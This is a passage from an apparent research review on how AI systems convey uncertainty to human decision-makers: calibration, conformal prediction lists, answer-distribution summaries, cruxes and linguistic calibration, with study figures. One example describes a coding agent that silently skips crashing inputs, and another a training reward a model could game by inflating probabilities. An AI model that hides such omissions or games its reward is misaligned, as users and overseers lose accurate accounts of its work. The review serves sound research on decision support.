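The AI's 60 percent is an average over two very different groups, and only the officer can tell which group an applicant belongs to. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also applies to an AI whose probabilities are exactly right given everything it can observe, so better training on the same data wouldn't eliminate these cases.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose *human alignment* as a remedy. It requires that the true chance of repayment never fall when the AI's confidence or the person's rises. If this holds exactly, some policy that treats higher confidence as better news is the best policy overall. If violations are no larger than α, except in a small share of cases, the best such policy loses at most 2.5α compared with the best policy overall, when a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

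One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the reader's confidence. In the example, the AI would show a doubtful officer 10 or 80 percent and a confident officer 70 or 40 percent. An officer who approved only above 50 percent would then be right 75 percent of the time. This method requires the officer to report their confidence before seeing the AI's score. In data from four tasks, people seemed to make better decisions where the AI's confidence was better aligned with theirs, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

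### How much the AI adds

How much a message can help depends on what the AI adds to the reader's own evidence. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this as how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows the judgments people made would gain from also seeing the AI's predictions.

Guo and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays, with blood tests as the evidence of heart trouble. They defined the total available value as what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the radiologists' reports and five AI models together. Each model provided information unused in the reports that was worth at least 20 percent of that total. The reports also contained information that the models lacked. However, the researchers reduced each report to "positive," "negative" or "uncertain," which may make the radiologists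 appear to have known less than they did.

People may not use this extra information even when they see it. In data on detecting fake videos, the AI's predictions alone contained about 65 percent of the available value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 percent.

People may make better use of an AI's prediction when they are shown which of its information is new to them. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices, then let them revise each guess after seeing an AI's prediction. One AI used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. A standard explanation of how each fact had affected the prediction made little difference, and people's errors fell by 5.9 percentage points with it and 6.0 without it. When the explanation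 also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses, errors fell by 6.9 points. For an equally accurate AI that used only facts people could interpret, errors fell less with the highlights than with no explanation. The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge, so the gain may be different where people and AI each have evidence of their own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

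Readers also need to know what evidence they and the AI have in common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models *correlation neglect*, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If a doctor and an AI have both looked at the same test result, a doctor who makes this mistake takes the AI's agreement as confirmation and counts the result twice.

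In the model, the person and the AI both estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. Let p, h and a be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap has an expected loss of

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the loss is 1/(p + h).

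For example, suppose the person has eight equally good pieces of evidence, the AI has four, and prior knowledge counts for as much as another eight. Setting p = h = 1 then makes a = 0.5. The last column shows the results if the AI reports only the evidence the person lacks.

| Overlap | No AI | AI's overall estimate | Only the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of the AI's 4 pieces | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
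| 3 of the AI's 4 pieces | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

When the AI shares three of its four pieces with the person, its overall estimate makes the person's decisions worse, even though it contains something new. Sending the new piece alone makes them better, because the person then has nothing to count twice. In general, if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the AI's estimate always helps. Above one half, it helps only if

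a > (p + h)(2λ − 1)

With three-quarters overlap, for example, the AI would need more than eight pieces of evidence.

This result is theoretical, and the loan experiment offers little evidence that correlation neglect was the main problem there. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their specialists for it separately, and the scores didn't predict how much a specialist gained from the AI's help.

### What to send a reader who has other evidence

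A reader with other evidence needs to know how strong the AI's belief is and what it already takes into account. A loan officer might be told that an applicant is "55 percent likely to repay, based on income, employment and credit scores, but not the interview." An officer who has just heard that the applicant lost their job can lower that estimate, and one who is worried about the applicant's income can see that the AI has already counted it. A "yes" alone doesn't give the officer enough information to do either. If there isn't room for an exact number, a few levels may be enough, as in the fact-checking experiment, provided that two scores get different levels whenever the reader's own evidence could put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

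When the reader already has most of the AI's evidence, the evidence they haven't seen is more useful to them than the overall estimate. An officer who has studied the form gains more from "two missed payments that don't appear on the form" than from another probability based mostly on the form. To choose what to report, the AI needs some record of what the reader has seen or thinks. It could ask for the reader's estimate first, but this takes time, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate their views to influence the result.

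A two-level label remains a reasonable choice when a person has to make the decision, has nothing to add to the AI's score, and tends to override the AI wrongly. The sender can check the last two conditions by comparing past decisions with outcomes. If people's judgments improve predictions that already include the AI's score, the label probably discards information they could use.

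## Displays that show an AI's uncertainty in more or less detail

A loan officer using an AI's risk score sees one number, but a language model's answer may contain several claims, and a display can attach uncertainty to the whole answer, to each step of the argument or to every word. Experiments that vary the level of detail measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Trust* is a person's attitude to the AI, which researchers usually measure by asking people how confident they are in it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Decision quality* is how good people's choices are, given what they could have known and how serious each mistake is.

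### Whole answers, steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The participants, mostly graduates, had used language models before and didn't work in medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty, and the rest saw one of three displays:

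- **Whole answer.** The model gave a percentage for its answer, which appeared as a bar. This tells a reader how much to doubt the answer, but not where to look for a mistake.
- **Steps.** The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and gave each a percentage. After adjusting these scores with a published method, the researchers showed them in a diagram, where a reader could find the weakest argument.
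- **Words.** The researchers used the probabilities with which the model had generated each word or piece of a word, and shaded uncertain words red. A reader could find a doubtful name or number, although a red word may mean only that the model nearly chose a synonym.

The uncertainty of a word made of several pieces was one minus the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, if three pieces had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the word's uncertainty would be 0.26, even though the model had only a 41 percent chance of producing all three.

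| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent (an odds ratio of 1.62, after adjusting for differences between people and questions). But agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people's accuracy hardly changed. No display had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence in the AI.

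People who saw the diagram of steps clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 percent instead of 34. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and their confidence in their own answers was 0.40 standard deviations lower. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (34 percent of questions) than when it was right (16 percent), but checking often failed to uncover mistakes. One participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

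The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the source of the scores and the way they were drawn changed along with the level of detail. The researchers argue that each level needs its own methods. They also chose not to correct the model's overconfidence, to reflect the scores people would see in practice.

### A probability or a whole distribution

An earlier study, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), found that showing uncertainty improved accuracy. Its 445 participants each made 40 predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. The AI was right in 76 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the topic. People did much better with the AI's predictions than without them, and slightly better again when they also saw how uncertain each prediction was. The second gain was barely statistically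 significant (p = 0.049). Response times did not differ detectably.

In a second experiment, with 600 people, half saw a single estimate of the AI's probability and half saw a distribution of estimates. To create the distribution, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and ran the AI on all of them. The extra detail made no detectable difference to accuracy, time or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Decision theory would predict this, because only the average probability matters when there are two possible outcomes and the person must decide at once. The spread would be useful to someone who could gather more evidence before deciding, but these participants could not.

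Two differences may explain why uncertainty helped here and not with the medical questions. First, the medical AI was right on half of its yes-or-no answers, no better than chance, so the scores could help only by separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the earlier study, people would have done well just by following the AI, and only 7 of the 148 who saw its uncertainty outperformed it. Second, Marusich and colleagues used the known outcomes to check that their estimates distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. They acknowledge that a real system could not do this because it would not know the outcomes in advance.

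In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high detail about the AI's uncertainty. Both moderate and high detail improved participants' understanding of the AI and their mental workload, and these improvements accounted for effects on appropriate reliance. The researchers recommend moderate detail, and the difference they cite is that high detail did not make the AI seem more transparent. But perceived transparency did not account for any effect on reliance, so the results support showing some uncertainty more strongly than they support stopping at a moderate amount.

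### Lists that contain the answer at a chosen rate

A display can list the plausible answers instead of showing probabilities. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing these lists so that a set share of them, such as 90 percent, contain the true answer.

Suppose an AI gives probabilities for the possible causes of a software failure, and the team has records of 19 past failures with known causes. For each one, the team looks up the probability the AI gave to the true cause, then ranks the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the team wants its lists to include the true cause 90 percent of the time, the cut-off is the 18th probability. If that is 0.12, the team will list every cause of a new failure to which the AI gives at least 0.12.

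The method works because, if a new failure is like the old ones, the probability the AI gives to its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. It will therefore be in the first 18 places, and reach the cut-off, 90 percent of the time. For rates of 80 and 95 percent, the team would use the 16th and 19th numbers as cut-offs, which might be 0.28 and 0.04.

The table applies these cut-offs to two new failures. For the first, the AI gives a probability of 0.55 to the database, 0.25 to the network, 0.13 to permissions, 0.05 to memory and 0.02 to the disk. For the second, it gives 0.90 to the database, 0.06 to the network and at most 0.02 to anything else.

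| Rate | Cut-off | List for the first failure | List for the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | Database | Database |
| 90% | 0.12 | Database, network, permissions | Database |
| 95% | 0.04 | Database, network, permissions, memory | Database, network |

This works even if the AI's probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor ones make the lists longer or less informative. It does require new failures to resemble the old ones, and the rate is only an average. A 90 percent rate could mean 99 percent on easy failures and 81 percent on equally common hard ones. The rate is also an average over the sets of past cases a team might have collected. With only 19 past cases, about one team in twelve would get lists that contain the true cause less than 80 percent of the time. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*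 (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on too few cases.

### People deciding with lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks: identifying objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or the types of names in sentences. People received no help, the AI's three most likely answers, or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, and neither showed probabilities.

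People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three answers on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and more accurate than with no help by 0.8 to 1.0. The conformal lists had no consistent effect on how long people took. They averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and people benefited most when the list had one. On the emotion task, people were right 59 percent of the time with conformal lists and 55 percent with three answers, while the AI's top answer alone was right 67 percent of the time. On the names task, the AI alone was also more accurate than the people it was helping.

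Conformal lists have a less clear advantage over displays that include probabilities. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which 600 people chose among 1,000 possible labels for each of 16 images. Overall accuracy was 41 percent without AI, 63 percent with its top answer, 64 percent with its top ten and 66 percent with a conformal list. The top answers came with probabilities and the conformal lists did not. The small overall differences conceal larger ones between types of image:

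| Images | Average length of conformal list | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undistorted | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, distorted | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, distorted | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal lists helped most on hard images, where the AI's top answers were often wrong. On easy distorted images, the top answer was always right, so a list only added distractions. When the lists had about 91 labels, people with no AI did just as well, at 52.2 percent. Participants with top-ten displays or conformal lists took slightly longer overall.

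On average, people offered to pay more for the displays than they had gained from using them. When asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, they offered an average of $1.78 for conformal lists and $1.84 for the top ten. The displays had raised average earnings by only $0.98 and $0.88, respectively.

Some systems go further and make people choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports that, in a study of 2,751 people labeling images, participants did better when restricted to the list than when they could also pick another label. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), this is because people who were free to leave the list supplied a missing right answer less often than they made a mistake when the right answer was listed. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves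 Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a series of decisions in a wildfire game with 1,600 players. Those whose choices an AI had narrowed did about 30 percent better than players on their own and over 2 percent better than the AI. A strict limit is riskier when people have evidence the AI lacks, like the loan officer who has held an interview, because it can prevent them from using that evidence.

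Another trial shows that how often a list contains the right answer is a poor guide to how much the list helps. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues had 600 people classify photographs, biographies or voice recordings. For photographs of people at work, making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every age group widened the gap in average list length from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. With these lists, the odds of naming the occupation correctly rose by 37 percent for photographs of younger people and fell by 9 percent for older people, though the fall was not statistically significant. On all three tasks, equalizing the lists in this way made the benefits less equal across groups. The researchers recommend equalizing the length of the lists instead.

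### What a list leaves out

A conformal list doesn't show how likely each answer is. "Database, network, permissions" could stand for probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.13, or for three equally likely causes. If restoring the database is worthwhile only when the database is more than 40 percent likely to be at fault, the reader can't tell from the list whether to restore it.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how best to use a conformal list of possible answers. Someone with a calibrated probability can choose the action with the best expected outcome. Someone with a list might use it to check a guess, treat every item as equally likely, or prepare for the worst item. Preparing for the worst is best for someone who wants to limit their worst-case losses, but it gives unlikely items as much influence as likely ones.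 *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists with labels that several experts had chosen, and found that the lists usually included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

Lists can still save attention. Hullman and colleagues point out that a person facing a thousand possible labels may not find it worthwhile to consider them all, and a list gives them a place to start. Such a list requires a set of possible answers to choose from, which an open question to a language model may not have. A sentence could still describe the main answers the model might give.

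### Accuracy and the cost of mistakes

Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by how often they turn out correct. A doctor who tests for melanoma when psoriasis is more likely may be making a good decision, because missing melanoma is so much worse. Reader A in the software example should likewise hold back every change with a 20 percent chance of a fault, even though 80 percent of those changes are sound and holding them back would be counted as wrong.

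The medical, prediction and labeling experiments all counted mistakes equally, so the display with the highest accuracy might not be the best one for A. Suppose a conformal list for A includes only outcomes with a probability of at least 28 percent. For a change with a 20 percent chance of a fault, the list would contain only "sound." If A took that as a reason to ship the change, the list would do the same harm as B's label, which grouped 20 percent with the lower probabilities.

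## One-sentence summaries of what a language model might answer

You can ask a language model the same question many times and see what it answers, even when the question has no fixed list of possible answers. The *answer distribution* is the range of answers the model would give and how often it would give each one. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), mostly at Apple, studied whether a single piece of text can convey the whole distribution.

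One example is a question about the main city of France. A bare answer names Paris. Many systems would add a percentage, such as 75. A third kind of message includes the percentage and says the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. Readers who see only Paris and the percentage learn how much to doubt the answer, but not which other cities to consider.

### Predicting the next answer

Suppose that 50 answers to the French question name Paris 38 times, Marseille 8 times and Toulouse 4 times. Someone guessing which city the next answer will name would do as well with these three counts as with the full list. Kirchhof and colleagues define an ideal summary in this way. If A stands for the sampled answers, S for the summary and B for a further answer from the same model, the summary is ideal when

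I(A; B) = I(S; B)

where I is mutual information. A summary written from the answers can't contain more information about B than they do, so the difference between the two sides is what the summary has lost. Statisticians call a summary that loses nothing *predictively sufficient*. An ideal summary of the French answers wouldn't mention Orléans, even if Orléans was once the capital, because none of the answers do.

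The loss has the same form as the loss under log scoring, but uses another answer in place of the real outcome. It therefore measures how well the summary describes the model rather than the world. If all 50 answers contain the same error, the ideal summary will contain it too.

Nobody can list every sentence a model might produce, so Kirchhof and colleagues turn the definition into a test with missing words. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when it leads to the same prediction of every missing word as the sampled answers do. The test has five steps:

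1. Ask the model the question 50 times and keep the answers as a reference.
2. Collect 50 more answers and hide one word at a time, skipping common words such as "the."
3. Give a second model, the judge, the summary and an answer with a gap, and record the probability it assigns to each possible missing word.
4. Do the same with the 50 reference answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities and average it over all the gaps.

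The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If every pair of different words is equally far apart, this is the total variation distance. In one example from the paper, the missing word is the surname of Australia's first prime minister. With the summary, the judge assigns 0.70 to Barton and 0.28 to Deakin. With the sampled answers, it assigns 0.78 and 0.18, so about a tenth of the probability would have to move. Lower scores are better, and zero means the two predictions always match.

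### Testing the score

Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score on pairs of summaries where they knew which one was better. A model from Google wrote most of the summaries after seeing 50 answers to each of 3,000 factual questions. The bad summaries changed key facts, while the almost-good ones were accurate but left out some possibilities and details. The table shows how often each method gave the better summary the better score.

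| Better summary | Worse summary | Missing-word score | Judge asked to rate the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Good | Almost good | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| All options, with likelihoods in words | Most common answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| All options, with percentages | All options, joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% |

Asking a model to rate summaries is a shortcut that works only when the faults are obvious. These ratings did slightly better than the missing-word score on individual multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could calculate the true distance. The missing-word score is noisy for a single summary, so the researchers recommend averaging it over about 1,000 questions.

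People mostly agreed with the score. For 200 questions, raters saw ten sampled answers and chose the better of two summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the score's agreement with the majority was 0.69, compared with 0.72 between individual raters and 0.52 for the judge asked directly. However, the raters only compared texts and didn't have to use a summary to make a decision.

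### Asking for a summary or supplying the answers

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the models described their own answer distributions poorly when asked. The table gives scores for four of them, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason, then summarize | Given 20 of its own answers to summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
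| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

An ordinary answer is hard to improve on because it is already a perfect summary when the model always answers the same way, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. Even then, the summaries often listed alternatives. In one case, all ten sampled answers dated an artist's first solo exhibition to 1988, but the summary gave 1986 as a possible date. The summaries this model wrote after reasoning listed alternatives two-thirds of the time when its sampled answers essentially agreed and 85 percent of the time when they differed, so a list of alternatives was only weak evidence that the model was uncertain.

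Models trained to reason did no better. Kirchhof and colleagues also trained one model on 10,000 summaries written from samples. On one dataset, its score (lower is better) fell from 98 to 92 on the training questions but rose from 95 to 97 on new questions. The model had apparently memorized particular summaries without learning to describe its own answers.

When given sampled answers, the models did about as well as people. People who summarized Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions. A model may have no special advantage in describing itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models predicted their own measured behavior only moderately well (a correlation of 0.24), even when they saw the exact test questions. Given only a record of a model's past behavior, a different model predicted better than the model itself did (a correlation of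 0.28 against 0.19). The useful information was in the record, so another model could write the summary. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), training brought models' samples closer to distributions stated in the prompt, which is a different skill from describing their own answers.

### Faithful summaries that leave out the danger

A detail counts towards the missing-word score if it helps to predict words, whether or not it matters to the reader. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a model answers seven times who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four answers name Röntgen, two name Lorentz and Zeeman, and one names Becquerel. A summary that lists them all, with Röntgen as the most likely, scores 84. Adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays improves the score by 6, and making Becquerel the most likely winner worsens it by 8. A reader who only needs to name the winner gains nothing from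 the detail about X-rays, but the change to Becquerel would badly mislead them.

The mismatch can be much larger when a rare answer describes a very harmful outcome. Suppose someone asks a model what a script will do to their customer records. The model answers "sort" 48 percent of the time, "index" 48 percent and "delete" 4 percent, and these frequencies are calibrated. Deleting the records would be a loss of 1,000, and not running a harmless script would be a loss of 10. The expected loss is 40 from running the script and 9.6 from not running it, so the person shouldn't run it.

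In the table, distortion is the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities and those a judge would infer from the summary. For the second summary, the judge divides the 96 percent evenly among eight harmless words, including "sort" and "index."

| Summary | Distortion | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to sort or index the records | 0.04 | 30.4 |
| 96 percent likely to be harmless, 4 percent likely to delete the records | 0.72 | 0 |
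| 48 percent sort, 48 percent index, 4 percent delete | 0 | 0 |

The first summary has one-eighteenth the distortion of the second, but it leads the person to run the script. A faithful summary that includes everything is safe but gets long when there are many harmless variants. Length doesn't affect the score either. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting 50 answers together would probably score best, and they recommend reporting the length alongside the score.

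A more direct test is to compare the decisions people or models make with and without the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with two models and a set of company reports. The models classified part of a quarterly report as supporting a bearish, neutral or bullish view, then did the same from a summary about 4 percent as long. The classification changed for 31.5 percent of 300 reports when the models used the summary, compared with 7.0 percent when they reread the full text.

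The summaries left out caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts more often than other facts. Qualifying facts made up 25 percent of the facts in the reports but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored missing qualifications, 37 percent of the changed judgments returned to the original, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they restored the same number of other facts. Telling the summarizer to keep qualifications reduced the share of changed judgments from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

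### When answers differ from beliefs

A deeper problem with sampling is that a model's answers may vary less than its belief implies they should. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, although it gave the right probabilities when asked to describe the distribution. On 100 survey questions, its direct estimate of how Americans had answered was off by a total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers sampled from simulated respondents. Training models to follow instructions made their sampling worse.

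If a model treated a factual question in the same way, it might believe A with probability 0.7 and still answer A every time. The missing-word test would then give a higher score to a summary that mentions only A than to one that conveys the model's belief. Jang and colleagues asked the model to imitate chance or a population, so their results don't establish how often this happens with factual questions. This behavior could explain some of the alternatives that Kirchhof and colleagues counted as unfaithful. Summaries written after reasoning included the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for ordinary answers, though listing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is right.

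A model's belief about a yes-or-no event is a single number, and the best models can report it well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability in some answers and make a decision or a bet in others. Smolin and Wilder then inferred one hidden number for each case and tested how well it predicted responses they had held back.

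For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses. For weak models, it gave much less. The summaries in the Apple research were poor, but they had to describe a whole range of answers, which is harder than stating a probability for one event. Kirchhof and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder included the much newer GPT-5.6, so current models may write better summaries.

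When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in their reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated. A report from a single run may therefore understate how much the model's view would vary from run to run.

### Finding the questions that decide a recommendation

Someone who receives a recommendation may want to know which assumption to check. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a *crux* as a sub-question that a model answers differently across runs and whose answer could change the conclusion. For example, a coding agent may skip every input that crashes its program. The user's decision to accept the work could depend on whether those inputs matter, but the agent may never mention them.

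Reber and colleagues collected nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find where the forecasts disagreed. They took up to 25 questions from each set, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both sets. They then repeated the count after randomly shuffling the questions between the sets.

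| Forecasts | Groups containing both kinds | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The questions the model named in advance differed systematically from those on which the forecasts disagreed. Before one game, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but one of the actual disagreements was about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Reading the cruxes from one finished basketball forecast worked better, but yielded only 29 percent of the cruxes in all nine. Five of the nine forecasts together contained 61 percent on average, and the number of distinct cruxes was still rising at nine.

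These figures count every crux equally, even though one might change a forecast by 1 percentage point and another by 30. Most of the forecasts came from small models, and the model that named cruxes for the Metaculus events didn't have the web searches behind the forecasts. Comparing runs also can't reveal an assumption they all share. If every run wrongly assumes that a backup exists, the backup won't appear as a crux or in a summary of the answers.

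### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give several answers in one response, each with a confidence. Unlike the training at Apple, theirs compared the answers with known correct ones. The reward was

number of correct answers − average squared error of the confidences

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the reward favors calibrated confidences.

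On a set of medical cases, the trained model's lists of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones. A model trained to give one diagnosis found 0.65 when run three times, and used 1,378 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 510. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-diagnosis model. The list is therefore more useful to a doctor who can test for several conditions than to one who must treat a single condition immediately.

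The confidences were well calibrated on the medical cases but not on trivia questions with some of the evidence removed. On those questions, the confidences for the three listed answers tended to add up to 100 percent, even though the right answer was on the list only 27 percent of the time. A reader would have learned how the listed answers compared, but not that all three were probably wrong.

The reward also doesn't depend on how serious each possibility is. In a list of three, an answer with probability p of being correct adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward if its confidence is accurate. This amount increases with p, so the list with the highest expected reward contains the three most likely answers. It omits a dangerous diagnosis that ranks fourth, however much that diagnosis would matter to the doctor.

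### Who pays for more samples

Sampling saves the reader some work but uses more computation. In the Apple research, one ordinary answer took 1.6 seconds and had 105 characters. A summary from ten samples took 3.7 seconds and had 175 characters, and one from twenty took 4.5 seconds and had 219. The reader waits two or three seconds longer and reads an extra sentence, while whoever pays for the model pays for ten or twenty additional answers. Developers separately need about an hour on eight specialized processors to score the summaries for 1,000 questions.

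Repeating a short factual answer takes little computation, but repeating a long research or coding task takes much more. Finding cruxes also requires comparing the runs, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 36 for nine runs to 435 for thirty. For one part of this work, recognizing equivalent questions, Reber and colleagues used a small model that needed an estimated 86 times less computation than a larger judge.

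Rare possibilities take the most samples to find. In the script example, ten samples have only a 34 percent chance of including "delete". With 50 samples the chance is 87 percent, and it takes 74 to reach 95 percent. The average missing-word score barely reflects this. For Qwen2.5 72B, it improved only from 84 to 82 between 10 and 50 samples and then stopped improving.

Suppose the summary mentions every sampled answer, and the person runs the script unless "delete" appears. Sampling 50 answers instead of 10 would then reduce the expected decision loss from 20.2 to 4.0. The 40 extra answers are worth generating if they cost less than 16.2 in total, in the same units. But if the model's provider pays for them and the customer bears the loss, the provider has little reason to generate them unless the customer can request and pay for them.

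## Long answers that let readers forecast well

A summary of sampled answers covers one question that somebody has already asked. A doctor who reads an AI's note about a patient may later need to know the diagnosis, the right dose or whether the illness is infectious, and the AI can't tell in advance which. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of judging such a text by the forecasts its readers make. Earlier researchers had checked whether a model's stated confidence in a single claim matched how often such claims were true. Band and colleagues extended the check to texts with many claims and trained a model to pass it.

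### The reader function

Someone asks a model for a text z and later faces a related question x, whose true answer is y. Band and colleagues represent this person with a *reader function* f, which takes the question and the text and returns a probability for each possible answer. A model is *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

This turns the problem of scoring a paragraph into the familiar one of scoring a forecast. Band and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is proper:

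reward = log f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. The result depends on the reader as well as the text. "Fairly sure" may lead to calibrated forecasts from someone who takes it to mean 70 percent, but not from someone who takes it to mean 90.

### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and a large set of trivia questions. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph, such as one about the novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. Training had two stages:

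1. The model wrote eight paragraphs for each request. A larger model, Claude 2, merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. The small model then learned from 10,000 such requests to write the merged kind of paragraph directly.
2. The model wrote paragraphs for a separate set of 40,000 requests. A simulated reader listed the answers that each paragraph suggested to the original question and gave each a probability. The model received the reward above.

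The simulated reader consisted of two small models trained to imitate the forecasts Claude made from the paragraph alone. Real readers would have been too slow and expensive at this stage.

The reward heavily penalizes false certainty. Band and colleagues treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000, so the worst score is −9.2. Suppose one answer is right 60 percent of the time and another is right the remaining 40 percent. A paragraph that presents the first as certain scores −3.7 on average, while one that gives both probabilities scores −0.67.

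The simulated reader's probabilities need not add up to 1, so the model could raise its reward by writing text that makes every answer look likely. To prevent this, Band and colleagues reduce the reward by a multiple of the difference between the total and 1. If the probabilities add up to 1, multiplying them all by a factor Z > 1 raises the reward by log Z but raises the total by Z − 1, which is always larger. The model therefore can't gain from inflating them if the multiple is above 1.

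### Accuracy and calibration

The main baseline was the same small model trained to answer correctly, without confidence statements. The table shows the accuracy of the reader's top answer, then the average gap between the probability the reader gave that answer and how often such answers were right. For the biographies, both figures apply to individual claims.

| Test | Trained for accuracy only | Confidence statements, stage 1 | Confidence statements, stage 2 |
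|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
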